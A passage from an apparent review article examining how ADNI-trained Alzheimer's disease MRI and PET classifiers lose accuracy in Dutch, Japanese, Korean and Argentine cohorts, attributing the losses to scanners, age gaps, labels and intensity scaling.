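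Researchers can separate the effects of the two differences by collecting data in which they do not always coincide. A study can recruit several ethnic groups and examine them all with the same scanners and diagnostic rules, as some American studies do. Cohorts in different countries can also use a shared protocol. *Multi-cohort and longitudinal Bayesian clustering study of stage and subtype* notes that ADNI, AddNeuroMed, AIBL and the Japanese ADNI had similar entry criteria for patients with AD. A shared protocol reduces the machine effect but may not remove it, as the British scans show.

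The most direct way to measure scanner effects is to scan the same people on both machines, because differences between a person's two scans cannot come from ethnicity. Abdulkadir, Mortamet and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of hardware heterogeneity on the performance of SVM Alzheimer's disease classifier*, used 518 scanning sessions from 417 ADNI participants, some of whom were scanned on two machines with different field strengths. These participants' scores from an AD classifier varied more between machines than between repeated scans on the same machine, enough that the classifier's diagnosis could change for a few of them. But the scores did not shift consistently up or down, and the variation was similar in patients and controls. Classifiers trained on scans from mixed hardware did as well as those trained on scans from uniform hardware. However, all the scans came from ADNI machines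 running a common protocol. To measure the effect of an older scanner in an ordinary hospital, researchers would have to scan a group of volunteers on both it and an ADNI machine.

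## The Netherlands: a different clinic population without a deliberate change of ethnicity

Moving a classifier to another country changes the scanners, the doctors and the way patients are recruited, even if nobody chose the new cohort for its ethnicity. In *Cross-cohort generalizability of deep and conventional machine learning for MRI-based diagnosis*, Bron, Klein and colleagues (2021) trained two classifiers on ADNI and applied them unchanged to memory-clinic patients from the Netherlands. The AUC for separating AD patients from controls fell by about 0.05. Ethnicity would therefore not be needed to explain a similar drop in another country.

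The ethnicity of the Dutch participants is unpublished. *The Dutch Parelsnoer Institute* (Aalten, Ramakers and colleagues, 2014) lists ethnicity among the data the clinics collected but gives no figures, and Bron and colleagues describe the groups only by sex, age and length of follow-up. Most participants were probably of European descent, like most older people in the Netherlands.

### Patients from eight memory clinics

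The Parelsnoer cohort comes from the memory clinics of all eight Dutch university medical centres, which began enrolling patients in March 2009. People referred with cognitive complaints could join if they scored at least 20 on the MMSE and no more than 1 on the Clinical Dementia Rating. Aalten and colleagues caution that results from this cohort apply to patients at academic memory clinics, not to those seen by family doctors or at community hospitals.

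The cohort has no healthy volunteers, so Bron and colleagues used people with subjective cognitive decline (SCD) as controls. These people had come to the clinic because they felt their memory or thinking was getting worse, but they did not meet the criteria for MCI or dementia. In ADNI, only 106 of the 520 controls had SCD.

| Group | ADNI: number | ADNI: mean age (SD) | Netherlands: number | Netherlands: mean age (SD) |
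|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 336 | 74.9 (7.8) | 199 | 73.1 (9.6) |
| Controls | 520 | 74.2 (5.8) | 138 | 63.2 (10.3) |
| MCI, converted | 231 | 73.7 (7.0) | 48 | 70.4 (7.9) |
| MCI, did not convert | 628 | 72.9 (7.8) | 91 | 68.8 (12.6) |

### Two classifiers and two versions of each scan

The simpler classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM). It multiplies the value of each voxel by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs AD if the total exceeds a cut-off. Training chooses the weights that leave the widest gap between the two groups, with some allowance for errors.

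The other was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which passes small filters over the scan in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. A CNN can detect combinations of features that a weighted sum misses, but it usually needs many examples. This one had 577,498 adjustable parameters and was trained on data from only 856 people. Bron and colleagues therefore made extra training scans by blending pairs of scans from people with the same diagnosis, 80% of one and 20% of the other, until each diagnostic group had 1,000 scans.

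Bron and colleagues trained both classifiers on two versions of the scans. For the minimal version, software moved and scaled each brain as a whole but did not warp it. The other version was a warped map of how much grey matter each voxel contained. Warping alone would hide atrophy, because it stretches a shrunken hippocampus to normal size. The software therefore divided each value by the factor by which warping had expanded that part of the brain. If a hippocampus was stretched to twice its volume, its values were halved, which kept the total amount of tissue the same. Dividing by the volume inside the skull then corrected for head size.

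The grey-matter maps worked better, raising the SVM's AUC in ADNI from 0.801 to 0.940 and the CNN's from 0.898 to 0.933. The SVM probably gained more because it has a single weight for each voxel, and without warping the same voxel can fall in the hippocampus in one person and in fluid in another. The maps also gave significantly better results for diagnosis in the Dutch cohort, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the classifiers more closely to ADNI.

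### How much accuracy the classifiers lost

The ADNI diagnosis figures come from cross-validation, with 10% of the AD and CN participants held out each time. Bron and colleagues then retrained on all of these participants for the remaining tests. To predict MCI conversion, they applied the same AD classifier to people with MCI, assuming that those whose scans already resembled AD were more likely to develop dementia.

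The table gives the AUCs for grey-matter maps, with 95% confidence intervals. The intervals in the last column are approximate and come from combining the two published intervals.

| Task | Classifier | ADNI | Netherlands | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD against controls | SVM | 0.940 (0.924–0.955) | 0.896 (0.855–0.932) | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.09) |
| AD against controls | CNN | 0.933 (0.918–0.948) | 0.876 (0.836–0.913) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.10) |
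| MCI conversion | SVM | 0.756 (0.720–0.788) | 0.665 (0.576–0.760) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.19) |
| MCI conversion | CNN | 0.742 (0.709–0.776) | 0.702 (0.624–0.786) | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.13) |

Bron and colleagues call the drop minor, which is a fair description of the AUCs for diagnosis, although the loss is probably real. They write that the Dutch intervals overlap with ADNI's, but the CNN's intervals do not, because the Dutch one ends at 0.913 and the ADNI one starts at 0.918. The loss looks larger when measured in errors. The SVM ranked a control above a patient in 6% of pairs in ADNI and about 10% in the Netherlands.

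Accuracy fell more clearly than the AUC, and its intervals in the two cohorts did not overlap. The ADNI threshold may have been wrong for Dutch patients, or the drop may reflect the different mix of people, since 59% of the Dutch group had AD, compared with 39% in ADNI. Sensitivity, specificity and calibration would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not report them.

A classifier trained within the Dutch cohort would have been another useful comparison, because a low score in a new cohort may only mean that the cohort is hard to classify. In *Reproducible evaluation of classification methods in Alzheimer's disease* (2018), for example, linear SVMs trained on ADNI had a balanced accuracy of only 67 to 76% on OASIS, but SVMs trained on OASIS itself did no better, at 64 to 71%. Without a similar figure for the Netherlands, it is unclear how much of the 0.04 to 0.06 drop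 any classifier could have recovered.

### Simple and deep classifiers

The Dutch results give no reason to prefer the CNN. Its performance fell slightly more than the SVM's in diagnosis and slightly less in predicting conversion, and the two classifiers did not differ significantly on either task in the Dutch cohort.

Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, reached a similar conclusion with a wider range of networks. They trained them on ADNI and did not use the test data until peer review was over. The table shows balanced accuracy for models trained on each person's first scan.

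| Classifier | AD: ADNI | AD: AIBL | AD: OASIS | Conversion: ADNI | Conversion: AIBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 88% | 88% | 70% | 75% | 60% |
| CNN, hippocampal region | 89% | 84% | 69% | 74% | 60% |
| CNN, whole brain | 82% | 83% | 67% | 69% | 52% |
| CNN, many small patches | 81% | 81% | 64% | 70% | 64% |

All four models diagnosed AD about as well in Australia's AIBL as in ADNI, but much worse in OASIS. Performance varied far more between cohorts than between classifiers. Wen and colleagues point out that AIBL's entry criteria and scanning resemble ADNI's, while the AD group in OASIS included everyone with a Clinical Dementia Rating above 0.

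They also expected that CNNs might overtake SVMs once larger datasets became available. Recent evidence is mixed. In *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026), features from a large pretrained model gave an AUC of 0.845 for AD, about the same as an ordinary CNN (0.846) and a little higher than an SVM (0.812), but this comparison did not test transfer between cohorts. In *LoV3D* (2026), which did test transfer, a deep model classified AIBL participants as CN, MCI or dementia with a balanced accuracy of 74.2% without retraining, compared with 61.4% for an earlier published model.

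Two classifiers with similar scores may use different parts of the brain, which could matter in a new population. In Bron and colleagues' visualisations, the SVM relied mostly on the hippocampus. The CNN seemed to make little use of the temporal lobe, where the hippocampus lies, and more of deep structures, the cerebellum and the white matter around the ventricles. Lesions are common in that white matter and are often caused by vascular disease, so a classifier that depends on it might make more mistakes where vascular disease is common. But the researchers used a different visualisation method for each classifier, and caution that this could explain some of the difference.

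### Younger controls

The 10-year age gap between Dutch patients and controls probably made diagnosis easier. Grey matter shrinks with age in some of the same regions as in AD. *Age Correction in Dementia* (Dukart, Schroeter and Mueller, 2011) cites work in which software that estimates age from MRI scans overestimated the age of people with mild AD by about 10 years. A healthy 63-year-old therefore differs from a 73-year-old with AD in both age and disease, and a classifier can benefit from both differences.

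Errors within age-matched groups fit this explanation. Falahati, Ferreira and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Age Correction on Multivariate Classification in Alzheimer's Disease*, trained a linear classifier on 297 AD patients and 340 controls from ADNI and AddNeuroMed, both groups averaging about 75 years old. Controls misclassified as patients averaged 79.1 years, compared with 74.5 for those classified correctly. Patients the classifier missed averaged 73.3 years, compared with 76.2 for those it detected. When the researchers subtracted the normal effect of age from every measurement, these age differences disappeared and accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.2%.

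Age alone separates the groups much better in the Dutch cohort than in ADNI. By a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed ages, ranking people by age without using the scan would give an AUC of about 0.76 in the Dutch cohort and 0.53, close to chance, in ADNI. The loss might therefore have been larger with Dutch controls in their seventies. This does not mean that age produced most of the Dutch AUC of 0.896, since the classifiers had learned from ADNI, where age was of little use for telling the groups apart. Bron and colleagues could have checked the effect of age by matching the groups for age or reweighting them, as in the AddNeuroMed comparison, but did neither.

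The closest thing to such a check is another Dutch study, *Pre-trained MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification models to classify memory clinic patients* (de Vos, Schouten and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained linear models on 76 AD patients and 173 controls from Graz in Austria, then tested the models at four Dutch memory clinics. The people with memory complaints there averaged 63 years and the AD patients 72.5, almost the same as in Parelsnoer. (The two studies share some clinics, so they may also share some patients.) The researchers first removed the effect of age, estimated from the healthy Austrians. Even after this correction, the AUC of the grey-matter model fell only from 0.91 to 0.86.

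That is reassuring, but two other features of the study complicate the comparison. The Dutch patients had milder dementia than the Austrian ones (average MMSE score 24.0 versus 20.4), which made them harder to detect. On the other hand, the correction for differences between the four clinics used the participants' diagnoses, which a doctor would not have for a new patient, and this may have raised the Dutch AUC. The threshold of 0.5 also worked less well in the Netherlands, where specificity was 84%, compared with 96% in Austria. Sensitivity was similar in the two countries (69% in the Netherlands and 66% in Austria).

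Similar age gaps occur in other external tests. *A reproducible 3D convolutional neural network with dual attention module* (2023) reports 83.4% accuracy for an ADNI-trained CNN on OASIS participants, but the patients averaged 77 years old and the controls 65.

### What made the Dutch test harder

Other differences made classification harder. ADNI's scans follow a common protocol, whereas Bron and colleagues list eleven combinations of scanner and settings for the Dutch clinics, covering three manufacturers, two field strengths and slice thicknesses from 1 to 2 mm.

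The Dutch controls may also have included more people in the earliest stages of AD. In the first Parelsnoer data, 40% of those with subjective complaints carried the APOE ε4 risk variant, compared with about 25% of ADNI's controls in Birkenbihl and colleagues' analysis. If some of these people already had slight atrophy, it would have been harder to distinguish them from patients with the classifiers. Aalten and colleagues argue that comparing patients with people who have complaints is more relevant to a clinic than comparing them with healthy volunteers. The Dutch test was more realistic than ADNI's in that respect, but it left out patients with other dementias, whom a clinic would also need to distinguish.

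These obstacles and the help from younger controls may partly cancel out, and the published figures do not allow anyone to separate them.

### Predicting conversion

Age helps little in predicting MCI conversion. Dutch converters were less than two years older than non-converters, and ranking people by age alone would give an AUC of about 0.54. The SVM's performance dropped twice as much for conversion as for diagnosis, as expected if younger controls had hidden part of the drop in diagnosis. But the CNN's drop was no larger for conversion than for diagnosis, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

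The labels also differed between the cohorts. ADNI's MCI group had memory problems, while the Dutch group included people with other kinds of impairment. Conversion in ADNI meant developing AD within three years, whereas in the Netherlands it meant developing dementia by the last available visit, one to five years later. The Dutch participants who did not convert were followed for an average of 2.2 years, so some of them may have developed dementia within three years. The analysis counts a high score for these people as an error, even though the prediction was right. About 80 other Dutch patients with MCI had too little follow-up to be included.

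Such mismatches are common. *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (2026) predicts progression over three years in its main data but only to the next visit in its external cohort. The systematic review *Limited generalizability and high risk of bias in multivariable models* found that even among studies that use ADNI, the share of people with MCI who converted ranges from 24% to 57%.

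But the length of follow-up may not explain much of the drop in performance in the Dutch cohort. Falahati and colleagues tested one classifier on the same 322 ADNI participants with MCI, using their diagnoses at 12 and 36 months. Accuracy rose from 60.9% to 66.8%, mainly because more people had converted by 36 months, while balanced accuracy rose only from about 65% to 67%.

Bron and colleagues' data do not justify their description of the drop for conversion as minor. The SVM lost more than a third of its advantage over chance. Wen and colleagues found a steeper fall in AIBL, where some CNNs did no better than chance, but they tested only 33 people with MCI, from a group considerably older than ADNI's. The Dutch sample was larger but included only 48 converters, so its results are compatible both with no loss and with an SVM AUC below 0.60 in Dutch clinics.

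## Japan: nearly the same protocol, a different population

The Dutch test changed the scanners, the recruitment and some of the diagnostic rules at once. Japan offers a cleaner test, because researchers there built J-ADNI as a close copy of ADNI. *A high-generalizability machine learning framework for predicting the progression of Alzheimer’s disease* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) trained a model on North Americans with MCI to predict who would progress to Alzheimer's dementia within two years, then applied it to J-ADNI without adaptation. The AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91 and accuracy from 88% to 84%. These are good results, but the model used clinical test scores as well as scans, and the scans had added little within ADNI. Other studies are better evidence of whether models based on brain scans transfer to Japanese patients.

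### A Japanese copy of ADNI

Researchers in Japan began discussing J-ADNI in 2006, when international trials of Alzheimer's drugs were about to start there. According to *Imago Mundi, Imago AD, Imago ADNI*, they designed its protocol to be as compatible with ADNI's as possible. The study enrolled 537 people at 38 sites: 154 CN participants, 234 with MCI and 149 with mild AD. *Japanese and North American Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative studies* (Iwatsubo, Iwata and colleagues, 2018) describes nearly identical entry rules for the two studies, with the same ranges on the MMSE and the Clinical Dementia Rating. Every J-ADNI participant had an MRI scan under ADNI's protocol.

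Because the protocol is shared, scanner differences should explain little of any loss in performance, so more of it must come from differences between the participants. The scans still differ somewhat in field strength. J-ADNI scanned every participant at 1.5 tesla and about a quarter of them also at 3 tesla, whereas ADNI moved to 3 tesla after its first phase.

The participants also differed in more than ancestry. The table gives Iwatsubo and colleagues' figures for people with MCI who had an amyloid test.

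| | ADNI | J-ADNI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 73.4 | 72.5 |
| Years of education | 16.1 | 13.5 |
| Family history of dementia | 54% | 26% |
| No copy of APOE ε4 | 45% | 51% |
| Two copies of APOE ε4 | 13% | 7% |
| Amyloid-positive | 75% | 67% |
| MMSE (out of 30) | 27.2 | 26.6 |
| Sum of boxes | 1.63 | 1.60 |

The gap in schooling was almost one standard deviation. Family history was twice as common in North America, perhaps because people with an affected relative are more likely to volunteer there. The APOE ε4 variant is generally less common in Asian populations, but the difference between these two groups is small enough to be due to chance.

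A translated test may not measure the same thing as the original. When examiners asked people with MCI to name as many animals as they could, the North Americans averaged 16.5 and the Japanese 14.5. For vegetables, the Japanese averaged slightly more, 11.2 against 10.8.

People with MCI also progressed sooner in Japan. Within a year, 29% had developed dementia, compared with 20% in ADNI, although the gap had nearly closed after three years (45% and 41%). There is therefore some label shift for a model that predicts progression within two years.

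### Ten numbers per person

Wang and colleagues wanted to identify people likely to decline quickly, so that drug trials could recruit them. They had only 829 training cases, too few for a large network to learn from reliably, so they restricted what the model could use.

Software cuts four boxes out of each person's aligned scan, around the left and right hippocampus and the front of the left and right temporal lobes. A CNN turns each box into 128 features. The researchers trained the CNNs to tell stable from progressive MCI and, at the same time, to reconstruct each box from its features, which makes it harder for a network to succeed by memorising individual patients. They then reduced the 128 features to one number per box using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the features that varies most from person to person.

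The scan therefore supplies four of the ten numbers that a linear SVM uses to make the prediction. The other six are age, APOE type (coded by its estimated risk, up to 11.6 for two copies of ε4) and four clinical scores. These scores are the MMSE, the ADAS-Cog (a longer cognitive test), the sum of boxes and the Functional Activities Questionnaire, which covers everyday tasks.

The training cases were 399 people with stable MCI and 430 with progressive MCI. The Japanese test used 80 stable and 118 progressive cases, so 60% progressed within two years, far more than expected from Iwatsubo and colleagues' rates. This is probably because Wang and colleagues could start the two-year period at any visit when a person had MCI. Someone who developed dementia in the third year could still count as progressive if the period started at a later visit.

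An accuracy of 84% means about 32 errors among 198 people. By a standard approximation, the loss of 0.04 in AUC has a 95% margin of error of about 0.04, so the true loss could be close to zero or as high as 0.08. For J-ADNI, the researchers averaged the outputs of ten models, which usually helps a little, while each ADNI participant got a score from only one. But J-ADNI recruited only people with more marked memory loss ("late MCI"), while the later phases of ADNI that Wang and colleagues used also included early MCI. People with such mild problems are probably easier to recognise as stable, so some of the loss may come from this difference in case mix rather than ethnicity.

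The original threshold of 0.5 seems to have worked in the Japanese cohort, since accuracy fell by only four points. But the main article does not separate the Japanese errors into missed progressors and false alarms, so one kind may have become more common. The team included researchers from Fujifilm's Imaging Technology Center, and the company has a commercial interest in the result, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

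### Scans or test scores?

Wang and colleagues also tested parts of the model separately within ADNI. Scans alone gave an accuracy of 78%. The clinical scores, age and APOE type alone gave about 85%, and adding the image features raised this to 88%. A deep network that received all the same data and made the final prediction itself reached only 83%, which is lower than the simple classifier's accuracy without images.

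In Japan, the full model was right 84% of the time, about as often as the model without scans had been in ADNI. The accuracy could have been about the same if the image features had been useless for Japanese patients and only the other data had worked. A Japanese result from scans alone would show whether the image features worked, but the main article does not give one.

The clinical scores unsurprisingly worked in J-ADNI, because the entry rules it shared with ADNI restricted people with MCI to the same range on the MMSE and the Clinical Dementia Rating. The labels are also partly circular, since doctors consider memory and everyday functioning when they decide that MCI has become dementia. A person whose scores are already close to the boundary needs to decline less to cross it. Scores from a hospital that sees all kinds of patients would not be aligned with ADNI's in this way.

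Test scores and other non-image data also transferred better than scans when Hüppi and colleagues applied their ADNI models to OASIS-3. Models restricted to the most predictive features did about as well in a new cohort as models that used all the features, which means many of the inputs were redundant.

### Scans alone in Japan

A Japanese group had already tested classification from scans alone, although mainly for the easier task of separating AD patients from healthy people. In *Machine Learning for Diagnosis of AD and Prediction of MCI Progression*, Syaifullah, Shiino and colleagues (2021) trained an SVM on half of their ADNI participants, using the volumes of regions across the whole brain, corrected for age and head size. A second version also used the MMSE score. The researchers tuned the settings on the other half of the ADNI participants, then applied both versions to four more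 cohorts.

| Cohort | Patients / controls | Mean age, patients / controls | Patients' MMSE | AUC, scan only | AUC, scan and MMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 180 / 272 | 74.8 / 73.5 | 23.2 | 0.956 | 0.991 |
| AIBL (Australia) | 72 / 447 | 73.1 / 72.4 | 20.5 | 0.954 | 0.979 |
| J-ADNI | 148 / 152 | 73.9 / 68.2 | 22.5 | 0.946 | 0.993 |
| OASIS (US) | 30 / 98 | 78.0 / 75.9 | 21.2 | 0.937 | 0.987 |
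| MIRIAD (Britain) | 46 / 23 | 69.5 / 69.7 | 17.4 | 0.993 | 1.000 |

The Japanese sample sizes and ages come from *Machine learning of brain structural biomarkers for Alzheimer’s disease (AD) diagnosis* (Shiino, Shirakashi and colleagues, 2021). Its AUCs are identical to those in the earlier paper, so both papers report the same test and the 2021 paper is not a replication.

The scan-only model's AUC fell by 0.01 in Japan. Given the sample sizes, the true change could be anywhere from a gain of about 0.02 to a loss of about 0.04. The Japanese AUC falls between those for the Australian cohort and OASIS, an American collection, so there is no sign that moving to an East Asian population lowered the AUC more than moving to another mostly white one. The highest AUC came from MIRIAD, whose patients were the most severely ill.

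The best cut-off for the scan-only model was also similar, at 0.48 in ADNI and 0.42 in Japan. With a cut-off of 0.5, Shiino and colleagues found a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 91% in Japan, compared with 87% and 90% in ADNI. Adding the MMSE eliminated the drop in performance, but this result is less impressive because the MMSE also helped determine the diagnostic labels.

As in the Netherlands, the controls were younger than the patients, here by almost six years. Ranking people by age alone would give an AUC of roughly 0.74. The age correction should have removed much, though perhaps not all, of this advantage. The Japanese controls were also less likely than ADNI's to have amyloid in the brain (23% against 44% of those tested), which may have made them easier to tell from patients.

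Subject to those reservations, ADNI-trained classifiers lost less performance in the Japanese cohort than in the Dutch one on the same task. The drop was about 0.01 in the Japanese cohort, which used ADNI's protocol, and 0.04 to 0.06 in the Dutch cohort, which came from ordinary memory clinics and was probably mostly European. The two tests used different classifiers, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that scanning and recruitment can matter more than ancestry.

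The evidence for predicting conversion from scans alone is more limited. Syaifullah and colleagues counted people as stable only after four years without progression, but J-ADNI followed its participants for three, so they compared progressive MCI with healthy controls instead. The AUC fell from 0.940 in ADNI to 0.924 in J-ADNI. This comparison tests recognition of early disease rather than prediction of conversion, because healthy controls are much easier to distinguish from future patients than people with stable MCI are.

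Shiino and colleagues predicted progression over three years for healthy people and people with MCI together. The scan-only model was right a little under 80% of the time, while predicting no progression for everyone would have been right almost 70% of the time. Almost none of the healthy participants progressed, so the model could do well partly by recognising who was healthy.

The most useful result concerns people with MCI who had positive amyloid scans. Half of those with a high MRI score developed dementia within an estimated 24 months, compared with an estimated 52 months for those with a low score. The MRI score therefore seems to help predict dementia in Japanese patients in a way that an amyloid scan does not. But this group included only about 40 people, and the 52-month estimate extrapolates beyond the three years of follow-up.

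### Korean hospitals

Korean researchers have tested classification from scans alone, without a shared protocol. In *Identification of Alzheimer's disease using a convolutional neural network model*, Bae, Lee and colleagues (2020) used 195 AD patients and 195 controls from ADNI and the same numbers from a hospital near Seoul, matched for age, sex and Clinical Dementia Rating. They trained a CNN on each dataset, using slices through the hippocampus and its surroundings, and tested it on the other.

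| Trained on | AUC in ADNI | AUC in Korea |
|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Korean hospital | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The ADNI models scored 0.06 lower in Korea than on ADNI data. Models trained in Korea reached only 0.91 there, so about half of the drop arose because the Korean cohort was harder to classify, even for a local model. The Dutch study had no locally trained model for comparison. The remaining 0.03 could come from differences in brains or in scanners, since the Korean hospital used only Philips machines and ADNI used three makes. Sensitivity fell from 88% to 76%, while specificity hardly changed (91% and 89%), so the additional errors in Korea were mainly missed patients.

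Bae and colleagues' data also suggest that the MMSE would have transferred badly. The Korean patients had about the same sum of boxes as ADNI's (4.3 and 4.5), but their average MMSE score was 18.4, compared with 23.0. The average Korean patient would have scored too low to enter ADNI. Healthy Koreans also scored almost two points lower than ADNI's controls. The Koreans had about five fewer years of schooling, which may explain much of the difference. A model trained on ADNI's MMSE scores would probably overestimate impairment in such a population. Test scores may therefore transfer well to a study that copies ADNI's entry rules but poorly to a hospital whose patients had less education, where a scan could be the safer input.

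In *On the reliability of deep learning-based classification for Alzheimer’s disease*, Song, Yi and colleagues (2022) used ADNI for testing instead of training. They trained on scans of 3,957 people from Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, all taken on Philips machines under one protocol, and tested on ADNI and three other Korean cohorts. A standard CNN had an AUC of only 0.827 in ADNI. Four changes to the method raised the AUC to 0.940 with the same training data and test participants, so ethnicity alone could not explain the lower figure.

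Two of these changes produced most of the gain. When the network processed each brain slice separately instead of stacking three slices, the AUC rose to 0.886. Instance normalisation, which evens out differences in contrast between images, raised it to 0.927. Performance also improved in the other Korean cohorts and on all three makes of scanner. Ten people were scanned at two centres, on a 3-tesla Philips machine and a 1.5-tesla GE machine, and the final model gave each person more similar scores on the two scans than the standard CNN did.

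Song and colleagues also tested the effect of the quicker, thick-slice scans that hospitals often use, which they simulated by keeping at most 25 slices of each original scan. With almost exactly the same ADNI participants, the final model's AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.875, a larger drop than Wang and colleagues found between North America and Japan.

More recent results from East Asia vary. Lee, Lee and Seo (2026), in *Enhancing Early Alzheimer's Disease Detection via Transfer Learning*, found that the performance of a model pretrained on large MRI datasets dropped considerably when they applied it directly to Korean data, and that further training on Korean scans reduced the drop. *Interpretable MRI-Based Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Risk and Progression*, by contrast, reports robust performance in a large Chinese cohort without retraining.

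## Argentina: a large drop on PET scans, and how much was due to preprocessing

When researchers tested ADNI-trained classifiers on MRI scans from the Netherlands, Japan and Korea, the AUC for separating AD patients from controls fell by about 0.01 to 0.06. Neural networks trained on ADNI lost far more on FDG-PET scans from Buenos Aires. *Validating Deep Models for Alzheimer's 18F-FDG PET Diagnosis Across Populations* (Massaroli, Chaves and colleagues, 2025) reports AUCs of 0.95 to 0.97 in ADNI for separating people with AD from people without it, but only 0.71 to 0.82 for the same networks in two Argentine datasets. Results were worse with a different way of scaling the brightness of the scans. One network scored as low as 0.64, and on the larger dataset the choice of scaling alone accounted for about half of that network's loss.

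### The patients and the networks

The scans came from FLENI, a neurological institute in Buenos Aires with closer ties to ADNI than a typical clinic. According to *Moving from neurodegenerative dementias, to cognitive proteinopathies, replacing “where” by “what”…*, in 2011 it became the first centre in Latin America to join ADNI's international network, and it recruited 60 people for an Argentine version of the study.

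Massaroli and colleagues trained three networks on ADNI and applied them without further training to their two datasets, FLENI100 and FLENI600. FLENI100 has 100 scans, 60 of them from people with AD. FLENI600 has 594 scans, 320 of them labelled AD.

The first network, Inception, is a CNN that receives 16 horizontal slices of the brain laid out as one picture. The second, a transformer, summarises each slice in 64 numbers and then compares every slice with all the others, so it can combine information from distant parts of the brain. The third, a pruned ResNet, is much simpler. It reduces each of 16 slices to a single number and classifies the scan from those 16 numbers.

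The table gives AUCs for the two-class task, with each scan scaled separately.

| Network | Horizontal slices | ADNI | FLENI100 | FLENI600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 16 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Transformer | 77 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Transformer | 16 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Pruned ResNet | 16 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

As in the Dutch study, the type of network hardly mattered. By a standard approximation, the AUCs have a 95% margin of error of about 0.03 in FLENI600 and 0.10 in FLENI100, so the differences between networks are too small to rank them, but the drops in AUC are far too large to be due to chance.

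### Two ways to scale a scan

Each voxel in a PET scan has a value that represents radioactivity. Besides the brain itself, that value depends on the tracer dose, the person's weight (the tracer spreads through more tissue in a heavier person), and the scanner's calibration and units. On ADNI's support pages, a user asked why some downloaded FDG scans have values below 1 while others have values in the thousands or tens of thousands. The answer was that those scans had not yet been put on a common scale.

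Massaroli and colleagues mostly used z-scores for this. A voxel's z-score is its value minus a mean, divided by a standard deviation. The global version uses the mean and standard deviation of a whole collection of scans, so it shifts and scales every scan by the same amounts. The per-image version uses each scan's own mean and standard deviation.

Suppose that a healthy person's parietal cortex, a region where AD typically lowers glucose use, reads 1.4 in ADNI, and that the same region reads 1.0 in a patient. A new scanner gives readings 1.4 times as high throughout the brain. (All the numbers are invented.)

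| | ADNI, healthy | ADNI, patient | New scanner, patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parietal reading | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Mean of this scan | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Standard deviation of this scan | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Global z-score, using ADNI's 1.0 and 0.40 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Per-image z-score | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

With global z-scores, the patient on the new scanner looks exactly like a healthy person in ADNI. Per-image z-scores avoid this because the scanner multiplies the reading, the image's mean and its standard deviation by the same factor, which cancels out.

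Inception's results in the two-class task follow this pattern.

| Scaling | ADNI | FLENI100 | FLENI600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global z-score | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Per-image z-score | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Min-max | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

In FLENI600, the loss relative to ADNI fell from 0.27 to 0.14. The patients, diagnoses and scanner were the same in both versions, so about half of the original loss cannot have come from the population. If the researchers had tried only global z-scores, a reader could easily have attributed the whole 0.27 to differences between Argentines and North Americans. In FLENI100, the loss fell by only about a quarter, from 0.31 to 0.23.

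Min-max scaling sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. It worked about as well as per-image z-scores, which is expected if the software scaled each scan separately. *ReMAP-PET* (2026) also scales each person's regional measurements this way, to remove differences in uptake due to the scanner, dose and physiology.

A scale factor common to all the Argentine scans need not have lowered the AUC, because it could have moved every score in the same direction and left the patients in the same order. Since the AUC did fall, the scale probably varied from one patient to the next, or the readings were so far outside ADNI's range that the network responded to them erratically. Knowing whether the global mean came from ADNI's scans or from each cohort's own would help to decide between these explanations, but Massaroli and colleagues do not specify this.

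### Why the ADNI result did not reveal the problem

The choice of scaling made almost no difference in ADNI, probably because ADNI had already scaled each scan. ADNI describes four versions of each PET scan. The third and fourth have a grid of 160 × 160 × 96 voxels and are scaled so that the average within a mask drawn for each person is exactly 1. Massaroli and colleagues' ADNI scans have the same dimensions. If the scans came from either version, Massaroli and colleagues applied "global" z-scores to scans that ADNI had already scaled individually, while the Argentine scans may have had no such scaling.

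ADNI did not intend this scaling to be final. In an exchange about FDG scans on the study's website, Koeppe explains that users can rescale them to any reference they like, such as the pons, a part of the brainstem (Hubrich and Koeppe, 2016). The choice matters because scaling can remove signs of disease. If AD lowers glucose use throughout the brain, dividing by the brain's own average hides the overall decline and leaves only the regional pattern. Per-image scaling still gave better results in Argentina, so whatever it removed was less useful to the network than a consistent scale.

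The abstract also lists "correct sampling selection" as a key factor, but its effect was much smaller. ADNI scanned many people repeatedly, and a network trained on several scans of one person may partly memorise that person. In a version of the task with three diagnoses, training only on each person's first scan raised Inception's AUC by 0.02 in FLENI100 and 0.03 in FLENI600. Giving the transformer 77 slices instead of 16 raised its two-class AUC by 0.03 to 0.04 in FLENI100 and by 0.02 or less in FLENI600. Changes this small could be due to chance, although more slices never made the result worse.

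### Labels based on biomarkers

The remaining loss may come partly from the labels. ADNI's labels are clinical diagnoses, while FLENI100's were based on biomarkers. Patients in FLENI100's AD group had abnormal amyloid and tau in the spinal fluid or a positive scan with PIB, a tracer that binds to amyloid, and controls had negative biomarkers. Both groups could include people with MCI, so patients could count as having AD before they had dementia.

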